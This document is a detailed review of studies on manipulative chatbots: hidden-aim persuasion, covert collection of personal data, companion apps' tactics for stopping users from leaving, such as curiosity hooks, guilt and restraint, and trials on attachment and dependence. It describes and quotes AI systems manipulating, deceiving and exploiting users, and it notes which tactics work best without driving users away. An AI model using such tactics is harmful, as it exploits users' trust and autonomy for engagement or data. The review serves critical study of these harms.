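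When GPT-4o did have the list, 46 per cent of its replies in the emotional scenarios created good feelings about the option it was promoting, while 5 per cent used guilt. The list may also have made its hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29 per cent of participants who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent for the version without it, although this difference could be due to chance.

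Akbulut and colleagues did measure tactics in both versions of their chatbot, though only in the policy experiments. They distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative cues) from its efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour). They looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, blaming an outside group, and undermining people's trust in their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the hidden aim.

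Propensity therefore more than tripled, but efficacy hardly changed. In the policy experiments, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In the finance and health experiments, instructions to manipulate made Gemini more effective on some measures, but the researchers didn't count cues there, so it is unclear whether the cues were responsible.

Some cues may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations. Gemini may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. Jessie's plea kept people talking, which an appeal can do without changing their minds.

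The counts are uncertain because another language model did the counting. It matched experts' judgements on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but matched human judgements on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

Shen and colleagues tested whether detecting manipulation in a conversation would show how much it had changed someone's beliefs. They applied nine existing measures of manipulation, dishonesty or persuasion to 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (about −0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

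These results make it hard to judge a chatbot's influence by whether it uses recognisable tricks. A user may be unmoved by a conversation full of guilt and urgency, but change their decision after a calm one that leaves out the best option. Interfaces that point out manipulative tactics can therefore offer only limited protection. Trying to frighten someone out of thinking clearly is still objectionable when it fails, but a company that removed every appeal to guilt and kept the hidden aim might leave most of the harm in place.

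### What the chatbots knew about the participants

Sabour and colleagues gave every version of the chatbot, including the neutral one, the participant's personality scores. These came from a ten-item questionnaire with two questions for each of five traits, such as agreeableness and emotional stability. The researchers chose a short, rough test because they assumed that a real system would have only an approximate idea of its user's personality.

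Every chatbot in the experiment had the participant's personality scores, so the experiment can't show what the scores contributed. The 42.3 per cent in the emotional scenarios is the result for chatbots with a hidden aim, and the 12.8 per cent is the result for neutral ones. The hidden aim might have been just as effective without any information about the participant, or the scores might have been essential, since only the chatbots with a hidden aim were instructed to consider the participant's weaknesses. Settling this would take two more groups, one with a neutral chatbot and one with a hidden-aim chatbot, both without the scores.

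The researchers checked which people were more likely to move to harmful options. None of the five personality traits was a significant predictor in either set of scenarios. Lower self-esteem was, but only for financial decisions, and people who scored higher on a measure of commitment to social norms made better emotional decisions. The analysis tested 27 characteristics in each domain, and only these two of the 54 results were significant, when two or three would be expected by chance alone. The scores may still have been useful to the chatbot, because if it adapted successfully to each personality, people with different traits could all have been equally easy to influence.

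The personal information also suited the task poorly, because the scores described the participant rather than the imaginary user who had the problem. A chatbot could try to exploit a participant's anxious temperament, but it had no information about what made them anxious. Gemini had even less information in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, who describe no profile of the participants and leave highly personalised manipulation, companionship and romance to future work.

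Shen and colleagues came closer to testing what personal information adds. Participants in the United States and the United Kingdom picked a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or how to deal with loneliness. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the statement again.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six versions of the chatbot. Two had a harmful hidden aim, such as increasing the user's dependence, selling something or extracting data. Two had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, and two were neutral. One version in each pair received a profile.

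The profile contained much more information than the six facts in the debates with GPT-4 or the ten-item personality test. It covered the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, nationality, education, work, hobbies, relationship status and income, and how they used and felt about AI. It also included their personality, their moral values and how much they cared about goals such as wealth, fame and close relationships. The chatbots without a profile were told to keep their answers general and not to use what they knew about the user. This should have widened the gap between the chatbots with and without a profile, because a chatbot normally adapts to whatever its user types.

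Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average. This figure can't be compared with the 9.4 points in the British political experiments, because it counts changes in either direction, includes the neutral chatbots and doesn't subtract the change in a control group. Ratings would also change somewhat if people just rated the same statement twice. The median change was near zero, so a minority of large changes accounts for much of the average. A repeat of the experiment with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced an average of 15.8.

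The direction of change is more informative. When the chatbot had a harmful aim, the odds of a participant moving towards the belief that served that aim were 2.01 times as high. The paper describes this as "twice as likely", which overstates the effect. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have moved that way, about 46 would when the chatbot had a harmful aim.

That result combines the chatbots that had a profile with those that didn't. Shen and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the profile made beliefs change more, although their design would allow one. The profile did make GPT-4o's replies more personal. Two people who read a small sample of conversations rated personalisation at an average of 3.83 out of 5 when the chatbot had a profile and 2.00 when it didn't.

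The researchers also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final rating. A chatbot that could do this well might learn when to press a point and when to drop it. The correlations between predicted and actual changes in rating ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, which the researchers call moderate. The best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

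A guess that nobody's opinion would change would have been wrong by 15.7 points on average, the average size of the change. GPT-4o's predictions were only slightly better, with an average error of 14.3 points. DeepSeek V3.1 did about as well as the guess, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse, with errors of 15.9 and 16.6 points. The models could pick up some signs of which way a person's opinion was moving, but they were poor at judging how far.

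Giving the models the participant's profile made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453, and Gemini's stayed about the same. Only DeepSeek's improved much, from 0.384 to 0.424. Once a model had the conversation and the person's initial rating, facts about their income, temperament and values evidently added little to its prediction of how far they would move. Similarly, personality traits did not predict harmful choices in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. However, a profile could still be useful for choosing what to say to someone, even if it does little to help predict their response.

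Neither study gave the chatbot anything like an emotional history. The researchers also avoided extreme or high-stakes situations for ethical reasons, and Shen and colleagues note that they may have underestimated the effects of manipulation as a result.

### Chatbots that start with nothing and ask

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how well a chatbot that starts with no information about its user can obtain it. They recruited 502 people who had used chatbots before and told them the study was about their experience of talking to one. Participants could discuss whatever they liked. They didn't learn until afterwards that most of the chatbots had instructions to collect personal information.

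The researchers compared four kinds of chatbot. An ordinary one had no instructions to collect personal details. A direct one asked for them at every opportunity. A third answered the user's question usefully before asking for something in return. The fourth, which the researchers call reciprocal, also showed sympathy by acknowledging the user's feelings, telling short stories about other people's experiences and promising confidentiality. The researchers ran each kind on three freely available models, two of them small, and changed only the instructions. Anyone who can publish a custom chatbot on a public platform could do much the same.

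More than 90 per cent of participants disclosed personal information to the chatbots designed to collect it. The researchers gave other people a form that asked for details in exchange for a more personalised conversation, and only 24 per cent filled in any of it. People also gave the chatbots fuller and more personal accounts. The comparison probably favours the chatbots somewhat, because the researchers had removed 30 participants who barely interacted with theirs, but the gap is still wide. A chatbot can ask for one detail at a time during a conversation the person is already having, whereas a form presents all its questions at once, before the person has received anything.

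Participants most often disclosed fairly ordinary information, such as their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned their health and income less often. The larger of the two Llama models seemed to obtain more information than the smaller one without making participants noticeably more suspicious.

The direct chatbot and the one that offered help first both collected significantly more personal information than the sympathetic one, although the paper's abstract describes the sympathetic approach as the most effective. The sympathetic chatbot did collect significantly more than the ordinary chatbot. Its advantage was that participants rated it as less of a privacy risk than the direct and help-first chatbots and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. One participant said its manner "made me feel comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns".

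The sympathetic chatbot also received fewer lies. Zhan and colleagues checked the answers of a sample of participants who admitted giving false information against the recruitment company's records, and confirmed 40 cases. Of these, 33 involved the direct chatbot or the one that offered help first, and only four involved the sympathetic one. The researchers counted every detail, true or not, so the totals for the more demanding chatbots include a good deal of false information. Someone who wanted to exploit the information might prefer a shorter and more accurate record.

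The results mean that a chatbot can start with no personal information, the lowest of the five levels, and get the same demographic facts that a researcher would put in a profile by asking a few questions. If the app also has a memory feature, the answers can become the start of an emotional history. Withholding a profile from the chatbot, or banning the company from buying data about its users, would do little to prevent this. Users who associate disclosing personal information with filling in forms might not notice that they are doing it in conversation.

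Sympathetic questions are also part of the service an AI companion provides. When Ruth writes that she has had a bad day, she hopes the companion will ask what happened, and she can't tell from the question how the company will use her answer.

Zhan and colleagues ended their experiment once people had disclosed the information and did not use it to influence anyone. In the other three experiments, the chatbots tried to influence people but did not try to learn about them first. None of the four experiments tested the whole sequence, in which a chatbot draws out a private fear, remembers it and later uses it to change what the person does.

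## Farewell messages in companion apps: an audit and follow-up experiments

The chatbots with hidden aims followed instructions written by researchers. De Freitas and colleagues instead studied what commercial companion apps already do when a user says goodbye. They then copied some of the apps' replies, including Jessie's "I exist solely for you", into experiments to see whether they keep people talking.

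A goodbye is valuable to a company because it comes before the user has left. Unlike someone closing a shopping website, who gives no warning, a user who tells a companion app that they are going to bed will probably wait a second or two for the reply.

### How often people say goodbye

The researchers searched three collections of conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations and misspellings. Farewells appeared in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. They also appeared in 11.8 per cent of conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness, in which 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Across all three collections, the figure was about 13 per cent. The "nearly a quarter" of users mentioned in the paper's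 closing discussion refers only to Cleverbot.

Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and the rate passed 50 per cent in some of the longest. The researchers conclude that the most involved users are especially likely to signal that they are leaving. Some of this pattern may arise because they searched whole conversations, and longer ones offer more chances of a match. Even so, an app that responds badly to goodbyes would do so most often to the people who have the longest conversations with it.

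### What six apps replied

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, opening with a casual remark and asking follow-up questions. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", chosen at random from a prepared list, and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, using a new account or conversation each time. Where an app offered many characters, they picked popular ones at random.

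Two of the researchers then sorted the replies, agreeing almost perfectly, and identified six manipulative tactics. The researchers call the second tactic in the table "fear of missing out".

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2 per cent |
| Curiosity hook | Hints at something the user will miss by leaving | 15.5 per cent |
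| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1 per cent |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that press the user to answer | 19.8 per cent |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2 per cent |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back or refusing permission to go | 13.4 per cent |

The shares add up to 107 per cent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

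PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59 per cent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 per cent, Replika to 31 per cent, Character.ai to 26.5 per cent, Chai to 13.5 per cent and Flourish to none. The paper's main figure, 37.4 per cent, is an average that leaves out Flourish; including it would lower the figure to 31.2 per cent. An abstract of the paper gives 43 per cent, which doesn't match the counts. De Freitas and colleagues wrote "over one-third" in a newer abstract for a talk in April 2026. None of these averages describes a typical user's experience, because every app counts equally however many people use it.

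The researchers included Flourish as a contrast. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated social purpose, and at the time it sold no premium extras. Flourish shows that a companion app can respond politely when people leave. It is weaker evidence that the business model explains the difference, since one app can differ from the rest in many ways. The rates for the other five apps don't closely match their sources of income either. Chai carried advertising and sold extras but had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika had no advertising and more than twice Chai's rate.

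The audit also doesn't show why the apps behaved this way, and the researchers leave open whether the cause was training, developers' instructions or some unplanned effect. On apps such as Character.ai, users create the characters, so a possessive boyfriend character who blocks the door may be acting as another user wrote him.

The researchers had no data on how people reply to goodbyes in human conversations, so some of the apps' replies in the most common category may be ordinary politeness. Hosts say "You're leaving already?" to guests, and a friend might ask one more question at the door. Restraint is harder to excuse as politeness, and it appeared in about 5 per cent of the five apps' replies.

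The user's messages were scripted, so the audit can't show how often real users encounter these tactics. Real people leave at different moments and often give a reason. But the audit does show that the apps used these tactics with very little information about the user, after only four exchanges of small talk. It didn't test how the apps treat someone whose emotional history they have stored for a year.

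*CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation for AI companions by other researchers, includes tests for whether a chatbot coercively prevents a user from ending a conversation. In one example of a safe reply, a chatbot playing a bartender closes the user's tab and lets him go home.

### Whether the replies keep people talking

Jessie's plea comes from the first experiment, in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed data from 1,161 people. After the 15-minute chat, participants had to choose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. The researchers left out the rarest tactic, ignoring the goodbye. A prominent button for ending the conversation then appeared, and participants could press it or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned a small bonus for each extra minute, but didn't know this when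 they decided whether to stay.

| Average after the goodbye | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies clearly outperformed the polite farewell on all three measures. The curiosity hook, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", had the largest effect, with a Cohen's d of 1.31 for messages. Jessie's plea not to be abandoned had the smallest effect and kept people for an extra 26 seconds on average. The times varied so much that a few people must have stayed for minutes while many left almost at once.

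The paper's headline finding is that these replies increased engagement "by up to 14×", and the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports it as up to 14-fold. The figure comes from the messages sent after the curiosity hook. People who saw the hook sent an average of 3.60 messages, almost 16 times the control group's 0.23. The increase of 3.37 messages is between 14 and 15 times the control figure, which is evidently what the researchers meant. Both multiples make the effect sound larger than it was, because the control group sent hardly any messages. People who saw the hook sent about three more messages, of roughly five words each, and stayed 82 seconds longer.

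The polite farewell is also a weak control because it closes the conversation and calls for no answer. Every manipulative reply gave people something to respond to, and in the hook, the chatbot withheld its "one more thing" until they did. A friendly question without pressure might also have kept some people for another message or two. The experiment had no group that received such a question, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of inviting a reply.

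Participants were also leaving because the researchers had told them to. They may have wondered whether answering Jessie was part of the job, whereas someone with a train to catch might ignore Jessie altogether. But most people doing paid online tasks want to finish, which would make them less likely to keep chatting. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

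After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. If the hook makes people more curious, and people who are more curious stay longer, curiosity may be part of the reason the hook works.

Curiosity helped explain the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This would fit people sending a short retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

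The absence of enjoyment matters for deciding whether this was manipulation, because if people had stayed for fun, a company could say it had offered them something they wanted. The evidence for what made them stay is weaker. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's replies but not people's feelings, which participants rated from memory after any further conversation, so someone who had just sent six more messages might conclude that they must have been curious.

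The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, 50 for each tactic. About 43 per cent of these people were polite, 31 per cent were curious and 15 per cent reacted negatively. Three quarters repeated that they were leaving. A person could fall into more than one category.

Everyone in the sample who answered the curiosity hook showed curiosity, often by asking what Jessie wanted to say. The other tactics mostly drew different reactions, and more than half of those who answered the emotional neglect or premature exit messages replied politely. After repeated pleas, one participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Restraint messages provoked the most hostility, from about a third of those who answered them, though one person offered to come back after eight that evening.

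This changes how the table of seconds and messages should be read. After a premature exit message, people sent an average of one more message, and for many of them it was a second goodbye. A company's software would record that goodbye as engagement, although the user was still trying to leave. It also takes up the user's time and gives the chatbot another chance to keep them there.

The politeness is also a reason to be cautious about the result for guilt. People may soothe a chatbot out of habit, as they would a stranger on the telephone, without feeling remorse that they would report on a questionnaire. Fifteen minutes is a short time to start feeling responsible for someone, and the researchers had doubted that guilt would have much effect in such a brief acquaintance.

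Some participants were upset enough to discuss the experiment on Reddit. One called Jessie "possessive and clingy", and another compared the message to a former partner who had threatened suicide. Jessie had no information about that relationship, and everyone in the group got the same reply, which the researchers had taken from a real app. A message that most people find silly can therefore, by accident, be painful to someone who has heard it before from another person.

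### Five minutes of conversation or fifteen

The second experiment bears most directly on the role of personal information. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 1,160 people from a sample chosen to resemble the American population. They randomly assigned each person to chat with Jessie for 5 or 15 minutes and to receive either the polite farewell or the curiosity hook. If the hook depends on rapport, or on how much people have said about themselves, it should work better after 15 minutes.

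The hook again increased time, messages and words by a wide margin, and the researchers found no significant difference between the short and long conversations on any of these measures.

A study can fail to find a difference simply because it was too small, as with several of the experiments on profiles, but that is less of a worry here. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that ten more minutes of conversation could have strengthened or weakened the hook's effect on time by at most about a quarter, and its effect on messages by at most about a fifth. The estimate for words is less precise.

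The participants' feelings followed the same pattern. After 5 minutes of conversation, average curiosity was 68 out of 100 with the hook and 50 with the polite farewell. After 15 minutes, the averages were 68 and 52. Enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58 in all four groups. Curiosity and enjoyment were strongly correlated across participants (0.74), which makes it hard to separate their effects on how long people stayed. But the hook raised curiosity and not enjoyment, and this comparison is more reliable than a mediation analysis because the researchers randomly assigned which participants saw the hook.

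This tactic kept people in a conversation they had said they were leaving, and it needed only the lowest of the five levels of personal information. Jessie had no profile of the participants and no memory of earlier conversations, and they had revealed very little in five minutes. The message that worked was the same for everybody. This makes sense, because people can want to know how a sentence ends without caring much about the speaker.

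The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot could keep people talking longer by using what it had learned about them. The wording of the hook was fixed, so nothing people revealed in the extra ten minutes could affect it. A companion that said it had been thinking about the user's job interview might hold that user longer than one that promised "one more thing" to everyone, but it might not, given how little profiles added in the political experiments. Testing this would require a third group, in which the chatbot built its hook from the conversation.

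Guilt could also affect users quite differently from curiosity. The researchers tested only the hook in this experiment, and they accept that tactics relying on guilt or obligation could be stronger in much longer or more intimate relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) offers a reasonable argument that they would be. It proposes that when a companion acts distressed, it draws on both the user's urge to look after others and their own need for closeness, so leaving becomes harder in two ways. Neither 5 nor 15 minutes with Jessie is a good test of this theory, because participants had little time to become attached.

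Real users often have much more at stake. The Harvard Gazette reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, and people interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that made their love conditional on the user's investment. If Ruth's companion begged her not to go after a year of evening conversations, she might react very differently from someone who met Jessie fifteen minutes ago. She might find it much harder to leave, or she might have heard the plea so often that she no longer noticed it.

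The experiments provide even less evidence about dependence, because they ended within minutes of the goodbye and participants never had to decide whether to open the app the next day.

### Which replies make people want to quit

A company gains little from keeping a user for another minute if the user then cancels. In the last experiment, 1,137 American adults imagined using a companion app made by a fictional company, Companiona. They read a single exchange in which the user said goodbye and the companion gave one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one. They then rated the following on scales from 0 to 100.

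| Reply | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise the app to others | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Curiosity hook | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |

Restraint and emotional neglect did badly on every measure, while the curiosity hook did no worse than the neutral reply on any. For the hook's effect on intention to quit, a simple calculation gives an interval from about 9 points below the neutral reply to 3.5 points above it, so any harm to the company was probably small. Premature exit scored slightly higher than the neutral reply on whether the company should be held liable, although the researchers write in the paper's discussion that it made no difference to any of the risks.

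The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was curter than the farewell in the earlier experiments. If it put some people off, the comparison makes the manipulative replies look less damaging than they were. Participants were also judging one line from an app they had never used. Someone who has confided in a companion for months might forgive a needy message, or find it touching. And many people who say they would cancel something never do.

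With those reservations, the two sets of results suggest that the curiosity hook would suit a company better than Jessie's plea. The hook gained 82 seconds without raising the intention to quit, while the plea gained 26 seconds and raised that intention by 24 points. The risk of losing customers may deter a company from offering a companion that grabs its user by the arm, but that risk doesn't protect users from the hook, since the people who read it were no more inclined to leave or complain.

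De Freitas told Laura Karpas, in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation, and that tactics users don't notice may be particularly harmful. His own data support a milder version of this claim. Participants rated the hook as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't mind it enough to want to quit. Perceived manipulation was the factor most consistently associated with wanting to quit, complain or sue, ahead of how rude or negative the message seemed.

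In their 2026 abstract, De Freitas and colleagues say that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent. They call this a "cognitive defense". The abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how strong this defence is or how many people have it.

The apps in the audit did not take full advantage of these effects. The curiosity hook appeared in only about 6 per cent of the five apps' replies to goodbyes. Emotional neglect was more common, though it would probably lose a company more goodwill and gain it less extra time from users. If the companies had been selecting replies for profit, one would expect the reverse. The mixture looks more like the result of language models imitating clingy characters in their training data, or of users writing such characters, than of a finished commercial strategy. A company that tested how its farewells affected both time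 spent and cancellations would have good reason to drop the pleas and keep the hook. Its users would then see fewer messages that they recognised as manipulation, but might spend longer trying to leave.

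## Trials over weeks: warmth, attachment and dependence

The farewell experiments were too short to show whether people grow attached to a chatbot or come to depend on it. Other researchers have had people use a chatbot regularly for five days to six weeks. In two of these trials, the researchers also chose at random whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

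The most detailed trial varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call this behaviour relationship-seeking. It includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and attempts to build a bond, such as gradually confiding in the user.

Researchers usually change a chatbot's manner by giving it written instructions. Kirk and her co-authors used a steering vector instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. If h stands for the model's own numbers at that layer and v for the steering vector, the next layer receives

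h + λv,

where λ sets the dose. At λ = 1, the model gets one full copy of the vector and becomes very warm. At λ = −1, the researchers subtract a copy, which makes the model cold and formal. At 0, the model behaves as usual.

The researchers found v using about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold. They adjusted v until adding it made the model more likely to produce the warm replies and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta makes freely available.

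Users cannot easily get a steered model to change its style. When simulated users asked for a change halfway through a conversation, chatbots following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Steering also made the model more sycophantic. In tests before the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but people with a warm chatbot probably also had one that agreed with them more. The chatbot's effects may therefore not come from its warmth alone.

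In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to either discussing emotional and personal matters or debating government policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions about a month later.

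### What warmth changed

The table compares people who had a warm chatbot (λ above 0) with people who had a cold one (λ below 0). All the ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with a warm chatbot |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.34 points higher |
| Finding the chatbot engaging | 7.40 points higher |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 points higher |
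| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.83 points higher |
| Relying on the chatbot for advice and problems | 2.71 points higher |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.47 points higher |
| Finding the chatbot helpful | 0.22 points higher, not significant |

Warmth clearly increased people's wish for future companionship (95 per cent interval 3.20 to 8.46 points). In the group that had only one session, warmth had no significant effect on this wish a month later.

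These differences probably overstate what a company would gain by making an ordinary chatbot warmer, because the researchers had made the comparison group's chatbots colder than normal. The experiments with matched and mismatched adverts had the same problem. The effects on attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were weaker at λ = 1, perhaps because people found such an effusive chatbot off-putting.

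Ordinary chatbots may already be close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues had another model score the replies of 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28. A company that kept the level of warmth users liked best could therefore unintentionally end up near the level that produces the most attachment.

People enjoyed the warm chatbots less over the month. They found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased, slightly faster with warm chatbots. The researchers interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also describe in addiction. The comparison with addiction needs some caution because the sadness increased mainly in the final week, when everyone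 was about to lose the chatbot and might have been sad about that without being dependent on it.

The researchers also classified people by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over time. About 23 per cent liked it less but wanted it more. The researchers estimate that having a warm chatbot instead of a cold one raises this share by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. For warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones, the increase is about 9 points, or one in 11. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, and it doesn't show that anyone found it hard to stop using the chatbot or saw less of their friends.

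At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. They were on a fixed wage, so the extra time was unpaid, but 44 per cent said goodbye. Moderately warm chatbots received the most goodbyes, but the average difference between warm and cold chatbots was not significant, partly because the coldest chatbots also received many. This weakens the case that warmth creates attachment strong enough to change behaviour, although goodbyes are an ambiguous measure because some people may have said them out of politeness, as they did with Jessie.

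Warmth had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small average effect, good or bad, over a month. People felt a little better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

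The topic mattered more than warmth for some outcomes. Discussing emotional matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.61 points and the likelihood of seeking future companionship by 7.50. The increase in reliance may come partly from the questions used to measure it, which asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions. Emotional health was also slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, after a month of emotional conversations than after a month of political ones.

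### Which of these results are randomised

The trial assigned warmth, topic and memory at random, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain their effects. Several of the trial's other findings are correlations. For example, people who were sadder about the end of each week's conversations were more likely to want AI companionship in future. The sadness may have increased that wish, but people who were already drawn to AI companions could easily have had both feelings.

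The comparison between a month of conversations and a single session isn't randomised either, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. About 44 per cent of people said goodbye after a month, and the reported odds ratio of 2.02 implies that about 28 per cent did so after one session. In the same comparison, political conversations appeared to improve emotional health, while emotional ones appeared to leave it unchanged. People who confided in the chatbot may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

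### The trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI researchers

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, studied loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked, which made nine combinations.

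The researchers detected no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. The paper's first version, from March 2025, had reported several significant effects, including that voice users became less lonely and less dependent than text users. Articles that rely on that version therefore describe effects the researchers no longer claim.

In the first version of their analysis, Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, after adjusting for their scores at the start. This was true whichever version of the chatbot they had.

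This link is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person talked. A participant who went through a divorce in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day does not rule this out. Heavy use may also cause harm, and both effects could occur in the same person.

Most participants didn't use the chatbot heavily. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the highest was under 28 minutes. Average dependence was also low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People used the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text, so a design can increase use without a detectable effect on dependence.

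Topic affected reliance in the trial by Kirk's team but not dependence in this one. This trial had about 330 people on each topic, compared with about 1,000 in the first, so it could have missed a small effect. The questions also differed, since wanting to discuss a problem with a chatbot is much milder than the distress at separation that the dependence scale covers.

### Trials that found less loneliness, or no habit

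The *International AI Safety Report* judged in 2026 that the evidence on the psychological effects of AI companions was mixed. One reason is that researchers compare chatbots with very different alternatives. In the research that De Freitas reviews, a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer, although people in the human group had met briefly beforehand. Students who had a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students without one.

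These results are compatible. An evening with a companion chatbot could be better for a lonely person than an evening alone, but worse than one with a friend. The chatbot's purpose also matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports on a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in which users' symptoms fell. The trial doesn't show how a chatbot built to be enjoyable would affect the same people.

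*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether using a companion chatbot would become a habit. For three weeks, participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group (22 per cent) said they had used it again, and only six were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 (62 per cent) had carried on playing. Word games are quite habit-forming, so they set a high bar for comparison, but most people seem to have given up the chatbot without much trouble.

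Average scores can hide individual problems. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), participants on average disagreed that they had any of five signs of dependence, but 14.8 per cent reported at least one by the end.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and saw more people in person. Their emotional state and wider wellbeing did not change significantly.

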